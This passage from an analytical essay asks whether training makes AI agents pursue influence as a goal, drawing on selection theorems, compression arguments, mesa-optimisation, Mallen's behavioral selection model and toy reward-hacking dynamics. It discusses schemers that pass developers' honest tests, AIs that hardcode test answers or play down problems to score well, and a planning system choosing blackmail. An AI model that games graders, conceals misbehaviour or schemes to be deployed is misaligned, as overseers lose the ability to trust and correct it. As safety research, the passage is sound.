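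The researchers then tried to predict from each agent's internal state at the fork whether the controls were swapped. On the first visit, their predictions were no better than chance because the corridor gave no clue. After the agents had entered one arm and come back, the predictions were 97–100% accurate for those with memory but stayed at 50% for the memoryless agent. A separate theorem shows that memory supports a model of what each action will do next if it also contains enough information to estimate the value of a suitable set of test goals. In the experiment, the best decoder for an agent with memory mispredicted the next position at the fork 17% of the time, compared with 46% for a guess that ignored the memory.

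### Where the goal comes from

None of these results proves that an agent must have a goal-like representation of influence, or of anything else. The agents in Richens and colleagues' theorem and in the fork experiment receive the goal as an input, along with the history. Nayebi's agents are told which bet they face, and the evaluator decides what counts as winning. If the server agent can carry out many different instructions that depend on permissions, a theorem of this form can show that it must know what a permission allows, but not that it would want the permission if nobody asked it to get one.

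One of Nayebi's corollaries comes closer to describing a drive. When an agent faces a mixture of regimes in which the same question has opposite answers, it can achieve low regret only by keeping track of the regime. Nayebi compares the persistent variables that track it to the functional role of emotions, which influence behaviour across many tasks. But such a variable represents the conditions the agent is in, which need not include an outcome the agent is trying to bring about.

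Virgo and colleagues do include a goal in their theorem. They begin with a "good set" of acceptable states, such as room temperatures between 19°C and 25°C. From this set they construct a second map, from each internal state of the regulator to the states of the world that would satisfy its goal. An observer can then describe a successful regulator as always believing that its goal is met. But the observer chose the good set, and a different observer could choose another for the same system. Under the theorem, the doorstop therefore has a goal in the same sense that the detective does.

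A goal can be inferred from behaviour, but only with more assumptions. Richens and colleagues point out that planning, inverse reinforcement learning and their own method each take two of three things (a world model, a goal and a policy) and work out the third. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal, but can determine it fully only if the observer knows the agent's optimal policy in several environments. It also assumes that the policy is optimal for some reward. If the policy came from habit, the method may still return a reward that fits it, just as the coherence theorems return a utility function for an agent that ticks boxes.

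### What the theorems add to the argument about openings

These theorems assume that an agent succeeds across a family of tasks, so they aren't evidence that a capable agent will succeed in situations it never met in training. A good training record doesn't establish success on tasks outside that record, where Bellot and colleagues showed that even an agent with a known goal can be unpredictable. Someone who used the theorems to predict that the server agent will exploit a new kind of opening would first have to assume that it is competent with such openings.

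Selection theorems support the claim that a system that reliably succeeds across a wide enough family of multi-step tasks must have predictive knowledge about whatever those tasks depend on. This partly supports the objector's third step, that exploiting a new kind of opening requires ranking actions by their effect on influence. Luck and local rules can't explain reliable success across a sufficiently varied set of openings that take many steps and leave little room for error, so a system that succeeded this way would need to know a lot about how influence works. But the theorems don't show that it must rank its actions by their effect on influence, so they don't prove the objector's conclusion.

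The conditional also counts against one reading of the coverage claim. In Richens and colleagues' proof, the agent needs to be competent only at a small set of simple either-or goals, yet the model recovered from them contains enough information, in principle, to pursue any well-defined goal in the same environment. An agent's knowledge can therefore extend well beyond what training rewarded it for doing. If a user asks the server agent to finish a migration no matter what, it could use what it learned about permissions from routine maintenance for that new goal. Any influence it gained this way would be a means to a goal it represents, so the influence-seeking would not be goal-free.

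The phrase "in the same environment" excludes some important openings. When a cloud provider introduces recovery contacts, it changes what actions can do, but the 2025 theorem assumes the probabilities of their outcomes stay fixed. The earlier result by Richens and Everitt is more relevant because it concerns agents that adapt to changes in the environment. Adapting to these changes requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals. Suppose a server's load and temperature always rise together. An agent can learn to predict both, and plan for any goal that involves them, without knowing which causes the other. If someone then installs a cooling system that holds the temperature down, the agent needs to know which causes the other to predict what will happen to the load.

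A developer can therefore learn more from what an agent's tasks depended on than from how many it completed. An agent that has managed accounts under many permission systems, some of them hidden or changing, probably knows much of what it would need to exploit a new one, while one that has completed as many tasks under a single fixed system may not. A developer cannot tell from either agent's record whether it would use that knowledge to gain influence without being asked.

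## Are goals the shortest description of varied successful behaviour?

The compression argument goes beyond the selection theorems by starting from the fact that a table of stored responses would be impractically large. According to this argument, when good behaviour is varied enough, the most compact way to produce it is to store a goal and a method for working out how to achieve it, and training tends to find compact solutions. An agent built this way could also work out what to do in situations it had never met, including new chances to gain influence.

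### Why search can be shorter than a list

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A trained network that does this is a "mesa-optimiser". Suppose training rewards a system for getting through one long, complicated maze. A list of every turn would be long, whereas a general program for finding paths is fairly short. If training favours short programs, it might produce a system that can solve any maze, even though it was trained on only one.

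Hubinger and colleagues also give a simple model of why varied tasks should favour search. They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Training has $P$ bits to spend. Building an algorithm that can do $x$ bits of searching for itself costs $f(x)$, and training spreads the remainder over $N$ kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. The total for each situation is

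$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

For example, suppose each bit of search takes 100 bits to build. If there are 20 kinds of situation, using those 100 bits for tuning would give each kind 5 bits, more than the 1 bit from search. If there are 1,000 kinds, tuning would give each only a tenth of a bit, so search is better. The two are equal at 100 kinds.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable simplifications. One that matters a great deal here is the assumption that each situation needs a completely distinct policy, so nothing the system learns for one situation helps with another. This is an extreme version of the coverage claim. If habits carry over between situations, as the bacterium's rule does, a planner offers less of an advantage in training.

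### Counting the bits

The same trade-off appears if we count how much an agent has to store. Suppose the server agent has four possible actions, each equally likely to be the right one. Recording the right action takes 2 bits, so a table takes 2 bits per situation. A rule that takes 20 bits and covers 50 situations uses 0.4 bits per situation. A planner takes 20,000 bits, including its world model and its goal, but adding situations doesn't make it longer. These numbers are illustrative, and the comparison holds only if all three methods produce the same actions.

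| Situations | Table | Rules | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,000 bits | 400 bits | 20,000 bits |
| 10,000 | 20,000 bits | 4,000 bits | 20,000 bits |
| 50,000 | 100,000 bits | 20,000 bits | 20,000 bits |
| 100,000 | 200,000 bits | 40,000 bits | 20,000 bits |

The planner is shorter than the table when there are more than 10,000 situations, and shorter than the rules when there are more than 50,000. But the agent may already have a world model it can plan with, perhaps because it needs one for repairs. If a new goal then adds only 500 bits, the thresholds fall to 250 and 1,250. The compression argument therefore seems more plausible for a system that already has a detailed world model.

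The result depends heavily on how broad the rules are. If each 20-bit rule covered 5,000 situations instead of 50, the number of situations needed to make the rules longer than the alternatives would rise a hundredfold, to 5 million for the full planner and 125,000 for the added goal. Existing knowledge also makes rules shorter. "Accept whatever widens access" is a short rule for an agent that already has the concept of access, and if that one rule covered every permission the agent met, a 500-bit goal would never be shorter. The compression argument is therefore much harder to make against a few broad rules than against the table.

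A more ambitious version of the argument applies compression to goals as well as behaviour. More intelligent systems represent the world more compactly, for example by storing a scientific law instead of thousands of observations. If their goals are compressed in the same way, simple goals should replace complicated ones. Simple goals may also be broad. A goal that applies only inside one room is more complicated than one that applies everywhere, because it needs a definition of a room that covers the awkward cases. A system with a broad goal can nearly always use more influence.

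This version is speculative, because what counts as simple depends on the concepts a system already has. "This company's servers" may be easier to represent than "everywhere" in a model trained on human writing. Training also penalises a simpler goal if it leads to worse behaviour. The exception is a system that already behaves well in training as a strategy for some later purpose. Its goal could become simpler without changing that behaviour, but its influence-seeking would not be goal-free.

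### A goal as a description

The shortest description of an agent's behaviour could mean either the shortest way for an observer to predict that behaviour or the shortest program that would produce it. A goal might be the shortest way to predict the behaviour without being part of the program the agent runs.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argues that beliefs and other mental states are real because they give observers efficient descriptions. He begins with a picture made of 900 black and white dots, which can be sent dot by dot in 900 bits. If the picture is nearly a row of black bars, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer bits. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some such description is shorter than the full list of dots, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

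He then imagines a chess-playing computer built from roughly ten trillion cells in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. An observer who knew only the rule would have to calculate the state of every cell over many thousands of steps to predict what the computer would do next, but one who recognised it as a chess player could work out the best move and would usually be right.

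The exceptions can be expensive, though. Suppose that "it wants control" predicts the server agent's action correctly in 90% of situations. To recover the exact behaviour, an observer must record which predictions are wrong and which of the three other actions the agent took. If a fraction $e$ of the predictions are wrong, this costs

$$-e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e) + e\log_2 3$$

bits per situation, or about 0.63 bits when $e$ is 0.1. That is more than the 0.4 bits that exact rules cost, so the goal would never become the shortest exact description of an agent that runs on those rules, however many situations the observer included. It would still beat the table beyond about 14,600 situations.

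An inexact description can still be useful. Dennett imagines two people betting on the same series of dots, one using a simple pattern with many errors and the other a complicated pattern with few. Both can get rich, and he sees no need to say that only one has found the real pattern. An administrator might likewise find "it wants control" more useful than a long list of rules, even if the list is more accurate.

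*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) shows how an observer can calculate whether an object is better described as a device or an agent. The object moves around a grid containing four coloured balloons. A device reacts to its last move and whatever is directly in front of it, while an agent heads for one of the balloons but sometimes makes mistakes. The observer starts by giving each explanation a probability of one half and updates on the object's moves. A device has 24 possible contexts with four possible moves in each, so it takes 48 bits to specify a device that always makes the same move in the same context. Specifying an agent's goal takes only 2 bits, because there are four possible goals and the agent's map and planning method are not counted.

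Suppose the object moves ten steps in a straight line towards the red balloon. In the simplest version of Orseau and colleagues' formulas, the goal of reaching that balloon gives these moves a probability of 1/11, or 1/44 after allowing for the four possible goals. All the devices together give them a probability of 1/286. The observer should therefore be at least 87% confident that the object is an agent, although a rolling ball would have moved in the same way. The researchers recognise a related problem. If the calculation penalises devices for the time they take to run but doesn't penalise agents for the time they take to plan, everything may look like an agent. They suggest compensating with a larger penalty for agents' goals.

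### A goal as a mechanism

A system can be described efficiently in terms of a goal without having a goal inside it. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays Go. The network plays at a high level even without the program's usual search through future moves. It only reacts to the position on the board, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights. Dennett explains how a very large number of small causes can produce such order when selection preserves whatever works. The principles of aerodynamics shape a bird's wing without being represented in it.

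Hubinger and colleagues distinguish a system's behavioural objective, which is whatever it appears to be optimising, from a mesa-objective, which it actually uses to choose between outputs. Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, because it behaves exactly like something that optimises for being a bottle cap. They expect a system with a mesa-objective to keep pursuing it when circumstances change, because the system computes its behaviour from that objective.

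A goal gives a causal reason to expect an agent to take new opportunities only if the goal is inside the agent, not just in an observer's description of it. Suppose two server agents accepted every useful permission they were offered in training, and "it wants control" is the shortest description of both. The first compares how much control it predicts each option will bring. The second has a hundred rules about forms and permissions. If someone offers them the new role of recovery contact, the first agent will accept as long as it understands what the role allows. The observer's description gives no reason to expect any of the second agent's rules to apply.

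*Chess bots do not have goals* makes a similar point about games. Many utility functions look like "trying to win" if the only options are legal chess moves, but only a few would still look like that in the wider world. An ordinary chess program does nothing to stop someone overturning the board. This example is somewhat weak evidence against the compression argument, because the program can't perceive the table or do anything except choose a move. A language model that reads email and runs commands doesn't have those limits. Still, a goal that describes its behaviour perfectly in one setting may describe it badly in another.

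The internal goal also has to be the right one. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a system that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. If it later encounters blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, it may search competently for the red objects. Compression might explain why training produced a system that searches, but reaching doors and reaching red objects both fit the training mazes. Similarly, an agent whose goal is to complete its forms wouldn't take up the role of recovery contact just because it can plan.

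### Is there a fact about what a system wants?

An instrumentalist, who treats goals as tools for prediction, could reply that the internal mechanism makes no difference. On this view, if "it wants control" keeps predicting the agent's behaviour well, the agent has that goal in the only sense that matters. They could add that a short, accurate description is itself a reason to expect the behaviour to continue, since scientists rely on simple laws to predict cases they haven't observed.

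Describing behaviour by its goal is often reasonable, but the description stays accurate only while whatever produces the pattern continues to produce it. "The mayfly is looking for water" was short and accurate until people built asphalt roads, which mayflies mistake for water. An observer who knew that the insect responds to polarised light could have predicted the mistake. Millhouse (2021) looks for a standard for real patterns that is more realist than Dennett's but just as flexible. He argues that if a physical system really has a pattern, a short program should be able to interpret the system faithfully as having it. This would exclude some contrived interpretations, but a short interpretation could still fail in a new environment.

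Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They think such a measurement shows only how well a formal model fits a system. They discuss a mouse that seems to be looking for cheese in a maze. If there is no cheese, random wandering fits that goal as well as any other route. If there is cheese, the mouse may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. A second mouse makes the problem much harder, because each mouse's best move may depend on what it thinks the other will do.

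They also see problems with looking inside the system. Different mechanisms can pursue the same goal, and part of a goal may lie outside the system, as when a mouse that reliably finds cheese is aware only of looking for something yellow. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained other classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. These classifiers did no better than chance.

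This is weak evidence that researchers can't find goals in agents, because the networks only sorted points into two groups and there was no reason to expect them to contain a goal-like representation. The conceptual problems are more serious, but they don't affect every useful question. A researcher who finds a state in the server agent that seems to track control can alter it and see whether the agent's choices change as predicted, including choices about unfamiliar permissions. The result would be evidence about whether that state makes the agent take new opportunities, though it wouldn't settle whether the agent "really" wants control or something very similar.

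Rajcic and Søgaard recommend observing agents in realistic simulations, without first deciding what their goals are. This avoids arguments about what a mouse wants. But agents that behave well in tests may behave differently elsewhere, so the tests would have to include the relevant kinds of opportunity to gain influence.

### Does training find the shortest program?

Even if a goal and a planner would be the shortest program for an agent's behaviour, training might produce something else. Training doesn't pick at random from the functions that fit the data. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, give the example of a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million pairs of such numbers, and almost all functions that fit the 992 problems give wrong answers to most of the others. Yet networks trained this way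 generalise to new problems.

Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which researchers deliberately looked for networks that did well in training but badly on new cases. They found many, often with parameters close to those of the network that ordinary training produced. The ordinary network got 98.5% of new cases right, while the bad ones got less than 53%, compared with 50% for guessing. Something in ordinary training steers it away from the bad solutions.

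Training can favour solutions that generalise without favouring the shortest program. In the experiment with strings of parentheses, the same penalty on large parameters favoured different rules in networks of different depths. Training also improves a network through small changes, so each stage on the way to a planner has to be useful, or at least not too harmful. Hubinger and colleagues call this problem reachability. A search procedure may not help until much of it is in place, whereas a new heuristic can help as soon as the network acquires it.

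Planning also takes computation every time the agent acts. With four actions per step, looking five steps ahead means considering 1,024 sequences, and looking ten ahead means about a million, while a stored rule needs one lookup. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect pressure for short programs to favour mesa-optimisers and pressure for fast ones to favour heuristics that training has worked out in advance.

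How much this matters depends on how training penalises running time. Some formal measures of simplicity add one bit each time the running time doubles, so a search through a million sequences adds only about 20 bits, which is trivial compared with a planner of 20,000 bits. But a network with a fixed number of layers has something closer to a hard limit, because it must finish each calculation within those layers. Hubinger and colleagues point out that memory relaxes this limit by allowing a system to save intermediate results. A language model can do this by writing out its reasoning, which gives it more room to plan than if it answered immediately.

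### Arithmetic by many small rules

Arithmetic is a useful test because it has short, exact algorithms that children can learn. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four language models answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They replaced the activity of one part of a model at a time with its activity on a different problem, and measured how much the answer changed. In Llama3-8B, the model they studied most closely, the parts they identified accounted for 96% of its performance on problems it could solve. In the middle and later layers, where the answer emerges, about 200 neurons per layer (roughly 1.5%) were enough.

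Most of these neurons followed simple rules. One responded to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and made numbers in that range more likely as answers. Others responded when one of the two numbers fell within a certain range. Nikankin and colleagues classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation as heuristics like these. Each heuristic makes the right answer slightly more likely, and together they are usually enough for the model to choose it. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics", distinct from both a general algorithm and memorised answers.

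A simplified example shows why such a collection can be effective. Suppose one rule indicates that the answer to 226 − 68 is between 150 and 179, another that it ends in 8, and a third that it leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158 fits all three. With 34 rules for ranges, 10 for last digits and 3 for remainders, 47 rules can identify any of 1,000 answers. The earlier count assumed that each rule handled a separate group of situations. Rules that overlap can cover far more, which makes it harder for a planner to be shorter than the collection of rules.

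Nikankin and colleagues also followed the heuristics through training. The heuristics appeared early, when they already explained most of the model's arithmetic, and gradually converged on the final set. The researchers found no sign that a general algorithm later replaced them. Earlier research had found that models given extra training on addition problems represent numbers using wave-like features, which Nikankin and colleagues regard as one part of a more complex mechanism.

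The experiment has limits. The researchers counted a neuron as following a heuristic if the problems that activated it overlapped by more than 60% with those the heuristic predicted, so the neuron may also do other things. The models also had to answer immediately, and the problems only used numbers up to about 1,000. A model that can write out its working may follow a general method even if it uses heuristics for each step. But for these models and problems, training did not produce a short algorithm even though one exists.

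The result also counts against the coverage claim. A kludge of narrow rules produced correct answers without storing each problem, because the rules applied in new combinations. Influence-seeking habits might combine similarly, though arithmetic is an easy case because every subtraction has the same structure and rules about last digits always hold. Rules about permissions, however, can stop working when someone redesigns the system.

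### The dispute over goal realism

Belrose and Pope use "goal realism" for the view that an AI's goals are more fundamental than its behaviour and explain it. They prefer "goal reductionism", the view that an AI learns many heuristics that different contexts activate, and that talk of goals summarises the resulting behaviour. They argue against the idea that training is likely to produce schemers, and put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

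One argument is that training should tend to mix goals with the methods for achieving them, rather than produce a separate "goal slot" that could hold any goal while the rest of the system worked out how to achieve it. A system this flexible would have to keep information that is useless for its present goal in case another goal needed it, and it would miss shortcuts that work only for one task. This is a good objection to assuming that every network has a neat goal slot, but it is weaker for an assistant that must carry out thousands of different instructions. Such an assistant needs much of that flexibility anyway, so it would have to keep some of the extra information even without a goal slot.

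They also argue that an internal objective may have little to do with how a system behaves. For example, a hospital planning system might prompt a language model for many treatment plans, use a classifier to estimate how likely each is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and pick the plan with the lowest score. If it generated more plans, it would find ones that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as cleaning the operating theatre for ever and never operating. It wouldn't start blackmailing the hospital into cancelling all surgery, even though that would prevent lawsuits.

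The example shows that search alone is not enough. But the classifier scores plans by their resemblance to past plans, so it is much like a habit inside a search procedure. A system that predicted the consequences of blackmail, and scored plans by whether those consequences included a lawsuit, might well choose blackmail. An internal objective is more likely to extend to new opportunities if the system applies it to predicted outcomes rather than to familiar features of plans.

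Belrose and Pope's third argument uses a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A frog that snaps at flies would do equally well if it were snapping at small black dots, as long as most of the dots were flies. Fodor thought this was a serious problem for the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope reply that the frog has no precise inner goal to discover, and that evolution needs only to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. They may be right about the frog, but the dispute about new opportunities concerns unlikely situations, such as someone throwing black pellets past the frog, where the mechanism behind the behaviour matters.

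According to several replies, goals are made of simpler parts but still matter. A reductionist can reduce a goal to a network's internal workings instead of to the behaviour in its training data, and researchers could then test claims about the goal by examining the network. People's goals presumably reduce to neural activity, yet people still make plans and deceive one another to carry them out.

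In a discussion of the essay, Steven Byrnes argues that Belrose and Pope misunderstand the role of simplicity. A program with a shorter specification leaves more bits free to take any value, so a larger number of complete programs contain it. Counting programs and favouring simple ones are therefore nearly equivalent, and neither predicts that networks should fail to generalise. Byrnes accepts that deception takes extra computation, because the system must keep track of both the truth and its story, and that this is some evidence against deception. But he thinks the difficulty of learning to plan and deceive matters much less if we already assume a powerful AI that can do both. In the earlier count, that assumption already covers the planner's 20,000 bits, leaving only the bits needed to specify the goal.

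Goal reductionism is also less reassuring about influence than it may seem. If every capable agent is a collection of heuristics, then heuristics can be enough to cope well with unfamiliar situations, as people do when they see and take an opening that nobody has seen before. Belrose and Pope leave open which learned patterns will guide an AI outside its training distribution. A developer who shares their view can doubt that the server agent has a hidden goal of control, but can't conclude from this that its heuristics will leave new permissions alone.

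## When does training favour one general aim over many local habits?

A server agent that trains on a few kinds of form could manage with a few habits. If its developers keep adding new kinds of task, the agent might keep adding habits, or a single aim that works for all the tasks might displace them. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), AI safety researcher Alex Mallen proposes comparing such possibilities by how far each pattern inside an AI would bring about its own selection.

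### Patterns that cause their own selection

Mallen's model is about cognitive patterns, computations inside an AI that affect its actions, perhaps only in certain contexts. A pattern's influence is the degree to which it is responsible for those actions. One way to measure this is to disable the pattern and see how much the probabilities of the AI's actions change. Suppose the server agent asks for broad access 90% of the time, but only 50% of the time when a researcher disables one circuit. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, is about 0.74 bits. If that figure rises during training, the circuit has gained influence.

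This is narrower than influence over events in the world, since a pattern could control every action of an agent that nobody uses. But a pattern that controls a widely used agent has a lot of influence over events too.

Mallen's main claim is that we should expect AIs to have patterns that gain influence through their own behaviour. Mallen calls some of these patterns motivations. An "X-seeker" favours actions that it believes will lead to X, where X could be high reward or just a closing bracket after every opening one. Mallen says this is only a model of behaviour and doesn't imply that the AI contains a mechanism structured like a belief or a motivation. Any behaviour fits some motivation, just as it fits some utility function, so "reward-seeker" may describe an AI well even if the AI has no goal-like representation.

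### The causal graph for a coding agent

Mallen uses a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, to work out which patterns training would select. In the example, an AI learns to write code, and its reward for each task is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a reward model. In simplified form, the graph is:

$$\text{actions} \to \text{tests passed and model's score} \to \text{reward} \to \text{influence in deployment} \to \text{long-term outcomes}$$

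Reward leads to influence because the training algorithm strengthens whatever contributed to the rewarded actions. To predict how strongly training selects a pattern, we work out what the pattern would do and trace the effects of those actions through to its influence in deployment. This is often easier for a pattern that competently seeks some X, because if X is a cause or a consequence of being selected, pursuing X will usually help the pattern to be selected.

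Training may not favour an aim when its target usually accompanies high reward but doesn't affect selection. Suppose the AI wants a high number in the log file that records its rewards. If it can only get one by passing the tests, training will strengthen this motivation. But if it can edit the log without changing the reward that the algorithm uses, the edit doesn't make training more likely to select it.

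Three groups of motivations do as well as possible on this graph.

| Group | What it seeks | Where that is on the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | Reward, or its own influence in deployment | At selection, or just before it |
| Schemer | A long-term outcome, such as more paperclips | After selection |
| Kludge | Several things that together earn full reward, such as passing tests and pleasing the reward model | Before reward |

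The motivation the developers intended may score lower in training than any of these. If one test in ten contains a mistake, an AI that cares only about correct code will pass nine, while an AI that cares about reward will write code that passes all ten.

The graph leaves out what developers do between training and deployment. They might run what Mallen calls an honest test, in which they credibly offer the AI a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker accepts, even though it knows the developers will then try to train the tendency away. Such tests make reward-seekers less likely to be deployed, but they also favour any schemer skilled enough to pass. However, a schemer risks losing the influence it has if it tries to copy itself to another computer or mistakes a trap for a real opportunity.

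Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) describes current AIs that write the expected test answers into their code or play down problems to score well. It calls this misbehaviour still somewhat incoherent, but increasingly like fitness-seeking.

### Seeking influence and happening to gain it

In Mallen's model, an influence-seeker is a kind of fitness-seeker that chooses actions by how much they will cause its own selection. It is very different from a goal-free habit, although both can gain influence.

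The server agent's habit of ticking the box for broad access doesn't depend on the influence it gains by doing so. An influence-seeker would tick the same box only if it predicted that this would help it get selected. If the developers ran an honest test that offered a large reward for requesting unnecessary access, the influence-seeker would leave the box empty to protect its chances of deployment, while the agent with the habit would tick it as usual. An agent that aims at influence may therefore make fewer obvious grabs for access than one that doesn't.

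Reward-seekers and kludges should also differ in how they respond to new opportunities. In a May 2026 clarification, Mallen writes that a competent reward-seeker has a reason to get what it wants in creative ways when these become available, whereas a kludge of drives tuned to the training tasks is unlikely to pursue highly unprecedented strategies competently. This is the weaker coverage claim applied to kludges, and it is a judgement about what is likely. The 2025 post allows for kludges of goals that would motivate an AI to take over the world if it had the chance. A kludge's behaviour in deployment varies drastically with what it contains.

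### Why variety might favour a general aim

Mallen argues against kludges by considering an AI in a new training environment. The AI has no habit suited to the environment yet, but it may already know what would score well. A general motivation, such as reward-seeking, lets the AI act on that knowledge immediately. The motivation therefore contributes to the successful attempts, and the training algorithm strengthens it. This happens again in the next new environment, whereas a local habit gets stronger only in the environments where it applies.

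Suppose the server agent trains on a hundred permission systems. A habit of ticking the third box on one supplier's form can earn reward in one of them, while a tendency to work out what the grader checks for and do it could earn reward in all hundred.

Mallen compares this with how language models learn. Each training text strengthens both the model's memory of the specific words that come next and any general rule that would have predicted them. The general rules are strengthened more often because they apply to more texts. A commenter broadly agreed, but pointed to research suggesting that larger models also memorise a larger share of their training documents word for word, so general rules and narrow memories can grow together.

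The argument works only if the AI already knows what would score well and the general motivation already affects some of its actions. Training can't strengthen that motivation if the AI never thinks about the grader.

### What keeps local habits in place

Mallen also gives several reasons why a kludge of separate drives might survive. One is that training may be less varied than it looks. If developers use only a few kinds of reward, such as one reward model and a set of tests, one drive for each kind would be enough to earn full reward, however many tasks there are.

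Training also stops well short of the best possible behaviour. Many current models probably finish training without learning some reward hacks that would have scored well, because they never tried them, so they stay closer to what they learned from text. Habits also have the advantage of speed. A fitness-seeker could use the same habits as shortcuts, but it would need to know when to override them, or it would behave just like the kludge.

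The order of training may also matter. If developers catch and penalise a crude reward hack early, the AI may never try a subtler version that they would have missed. Mallen thinks such path dependence is somewhat plausible, and that it would make the behavioral selection model a poor guide.

There is some evidence of path dependence in small networks. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then trained most of them again with a different object. After the second round, the agents still valued features of the first object, even when those features no longer earned anything. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents learned to value the second object's other feature much less than they otherwise would have. Swapping the order of the two rounds could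 significantly change an agent's final preferences. An early drive can therefore interfere with a later one, though colours and shapes in a maze are very different from reward and influence.

A simple calculation explains why early advantages can last. In *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, the research group Geodesic considers an AI that chooses between several actions. Training changes the score $\theta_k$ that determines how often it chooses action $k$ at the rate

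$$\frac{d\theta_k}{dt} = \pi_k\,(r_k - \bar r)$$

where $\pi_k$ is the probability of the action, $r_k$ is its reward and $\bar r$ is the AI's average reward. An action gains from being better than average, but also from being common.

In one of Geodesic's examples, honest work succeeds 80% of the time, a reward hack always succeeds, and anything else fails. If the AI starts with a 10% chance of honest work and a 1% chance of the hack, the average reward is 0.09. The score for honest work then rises at a rate of 0.071 and the score for the hack at only 0.009, even though the hack earns more reward. Once honest work makes up 99% of attempts and the hack the other 1%, the average reward is 0.802, so the score for honest work falls slowly and the score for the hack rises. With enough training the hack replaces honest work, but a real training run might end first.

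If two patterns earn exactly the same reward, the one with an early lead keeps it. Geodesic applies this to an aligned and a misaligned way of thinking that produce the same behaviour in training. Whichever is more common at the start becomes more dominant as training continues, and the training record looks the same in either case. But this calculation covers only one task, so we can't infer from it what happens as tasks become more varied.

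### A toy model with many tasks

*Physics of RL* (2026) addresses this question with a mathematical model. It hypothesises that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. It counts an attempt at a task as reward-seeking if the AI reasons about how to get reward and then acts on that reasoning.

Let $p$ be the probability that an attempt is reward-seeking. Let $R$ be the AI's average reward on those attempts, and $L$ its average reward on the others, when it relies on local habits. The expected reward in one environment is

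$$J = pR + (1-p)L$$

The difference $R - L$ is the skill gap. It is positive if thinking about reward currently helps.

The model represents $p$, $R$ and $L$ by their log-odds, here $z$, $x$ and $y$, so that each quantity stays between 0 and 1. If training follows the gradient of $J$, these change as follows:

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = p(1-p)(R-L)$$

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \alpha_R\,p\,R(1-R), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = \alpha_L\,(1-p)\,L(1-L)$$

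According to the first equation, reward-seeking becomes more common as long as it has the higher skill. In the other two equations, each skill improves in proportion to how often the AI uses it and to its learnability, $\alpha_R$ or $\alpha_L$, which is how quickly the skill responds to training.

For example, suppose that only 1% of attempts are reward-seeking, that they earn 0.6 on average while the others earn 0.2, and that both learnabilities are 1. Reward-seeking is three times as successful, but its log-odds rise at a rate of only 0.004. The log-odds of the local skill rise at 0.158, forty times as fast, because the agent practises it on 99% of attempts. The local skill soon overtakes the reward-seeking skill, so the skill gap becomes negative and reward-seeking declines.

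In a single environment, then, reward-seeking can win only if it starts with a large enough skill advantage and local habits don't improve too quickly, or if it starts with no advantage but its skill improves very fast.

### How much variety is enough?

When an AI trains in several environments, what it learns in one can carry over to the others ("transfer" in the model). Suppose the server agent trains in $N$ equally similar environments. If a fraction $c$ of each change carries over from one environment to another, the total change in each is $1 + (N-1)c$ times as large as it would be without transfer.

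Suppose the starting numbers are the same but there are 100 environments, and that reward-seeking and its skill transfer completely between them while local habits don't transfer at all. The log-odds of reward-seeking then rise at about 0.40 instead of 0.004, while the local skill still improves at 0.158, so reward-seeking takes over before the local habits catch up.

The number of environments needed depends on the prior, which is how common reward-seeking is before training. *Physics of RL* finds that plotting one against the other on logarithmic scales gives nearly a straight line. This follows from the equations above, because while reward-seeking is rare and transfers completely, its early growth depends almost entirely on the product $Np$. If 100 environments are just enough with a prior of 1%, about 1,000 are needed with a prior of 0.1%. So a very low prior delays reward-seeking but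 doesn't prevent it if developers keep adding environments.

That result depends on local habits being very narrow. Suppose half of any change in reward-seeking carries over to other environments. The table shows the ratio of how fast local skills improve to how fast reward-seeking spreads, as a multiple of that ratio in a single environment.

| Transfer of local habits | 10 environments | 100 environments | 1,000 environments |
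|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 0.020 | 0.002 |
| 5% | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If local habits don't transfer, every extra environment weakens them relative to reward-seeking. If they transfer a little, the effect levels off, in this example when the ratio of local habits to reward-seeking has fallen to a tenth of its original value. An agent that started with 1% reward-seeking and the skills above would then never become a reward-seeker, however many environments its developers added. If habits transfer as well as reward-seeking does, adding environments makes no difference.

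The case for a general aim therefore depends on something like the coverage claim, because variety in training replaces habits with reward-seeking only if the habits are too narrow to benefit from that variety.

*Physics of RL* also simulates environments that differ in how similar they are, how easy they are to learn and how skilled the AI is at the start. Transfer is weaker between less similar environments. Reward-seeking still increases with variety, as long as it gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as the local skills.

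### Objections and missing tests

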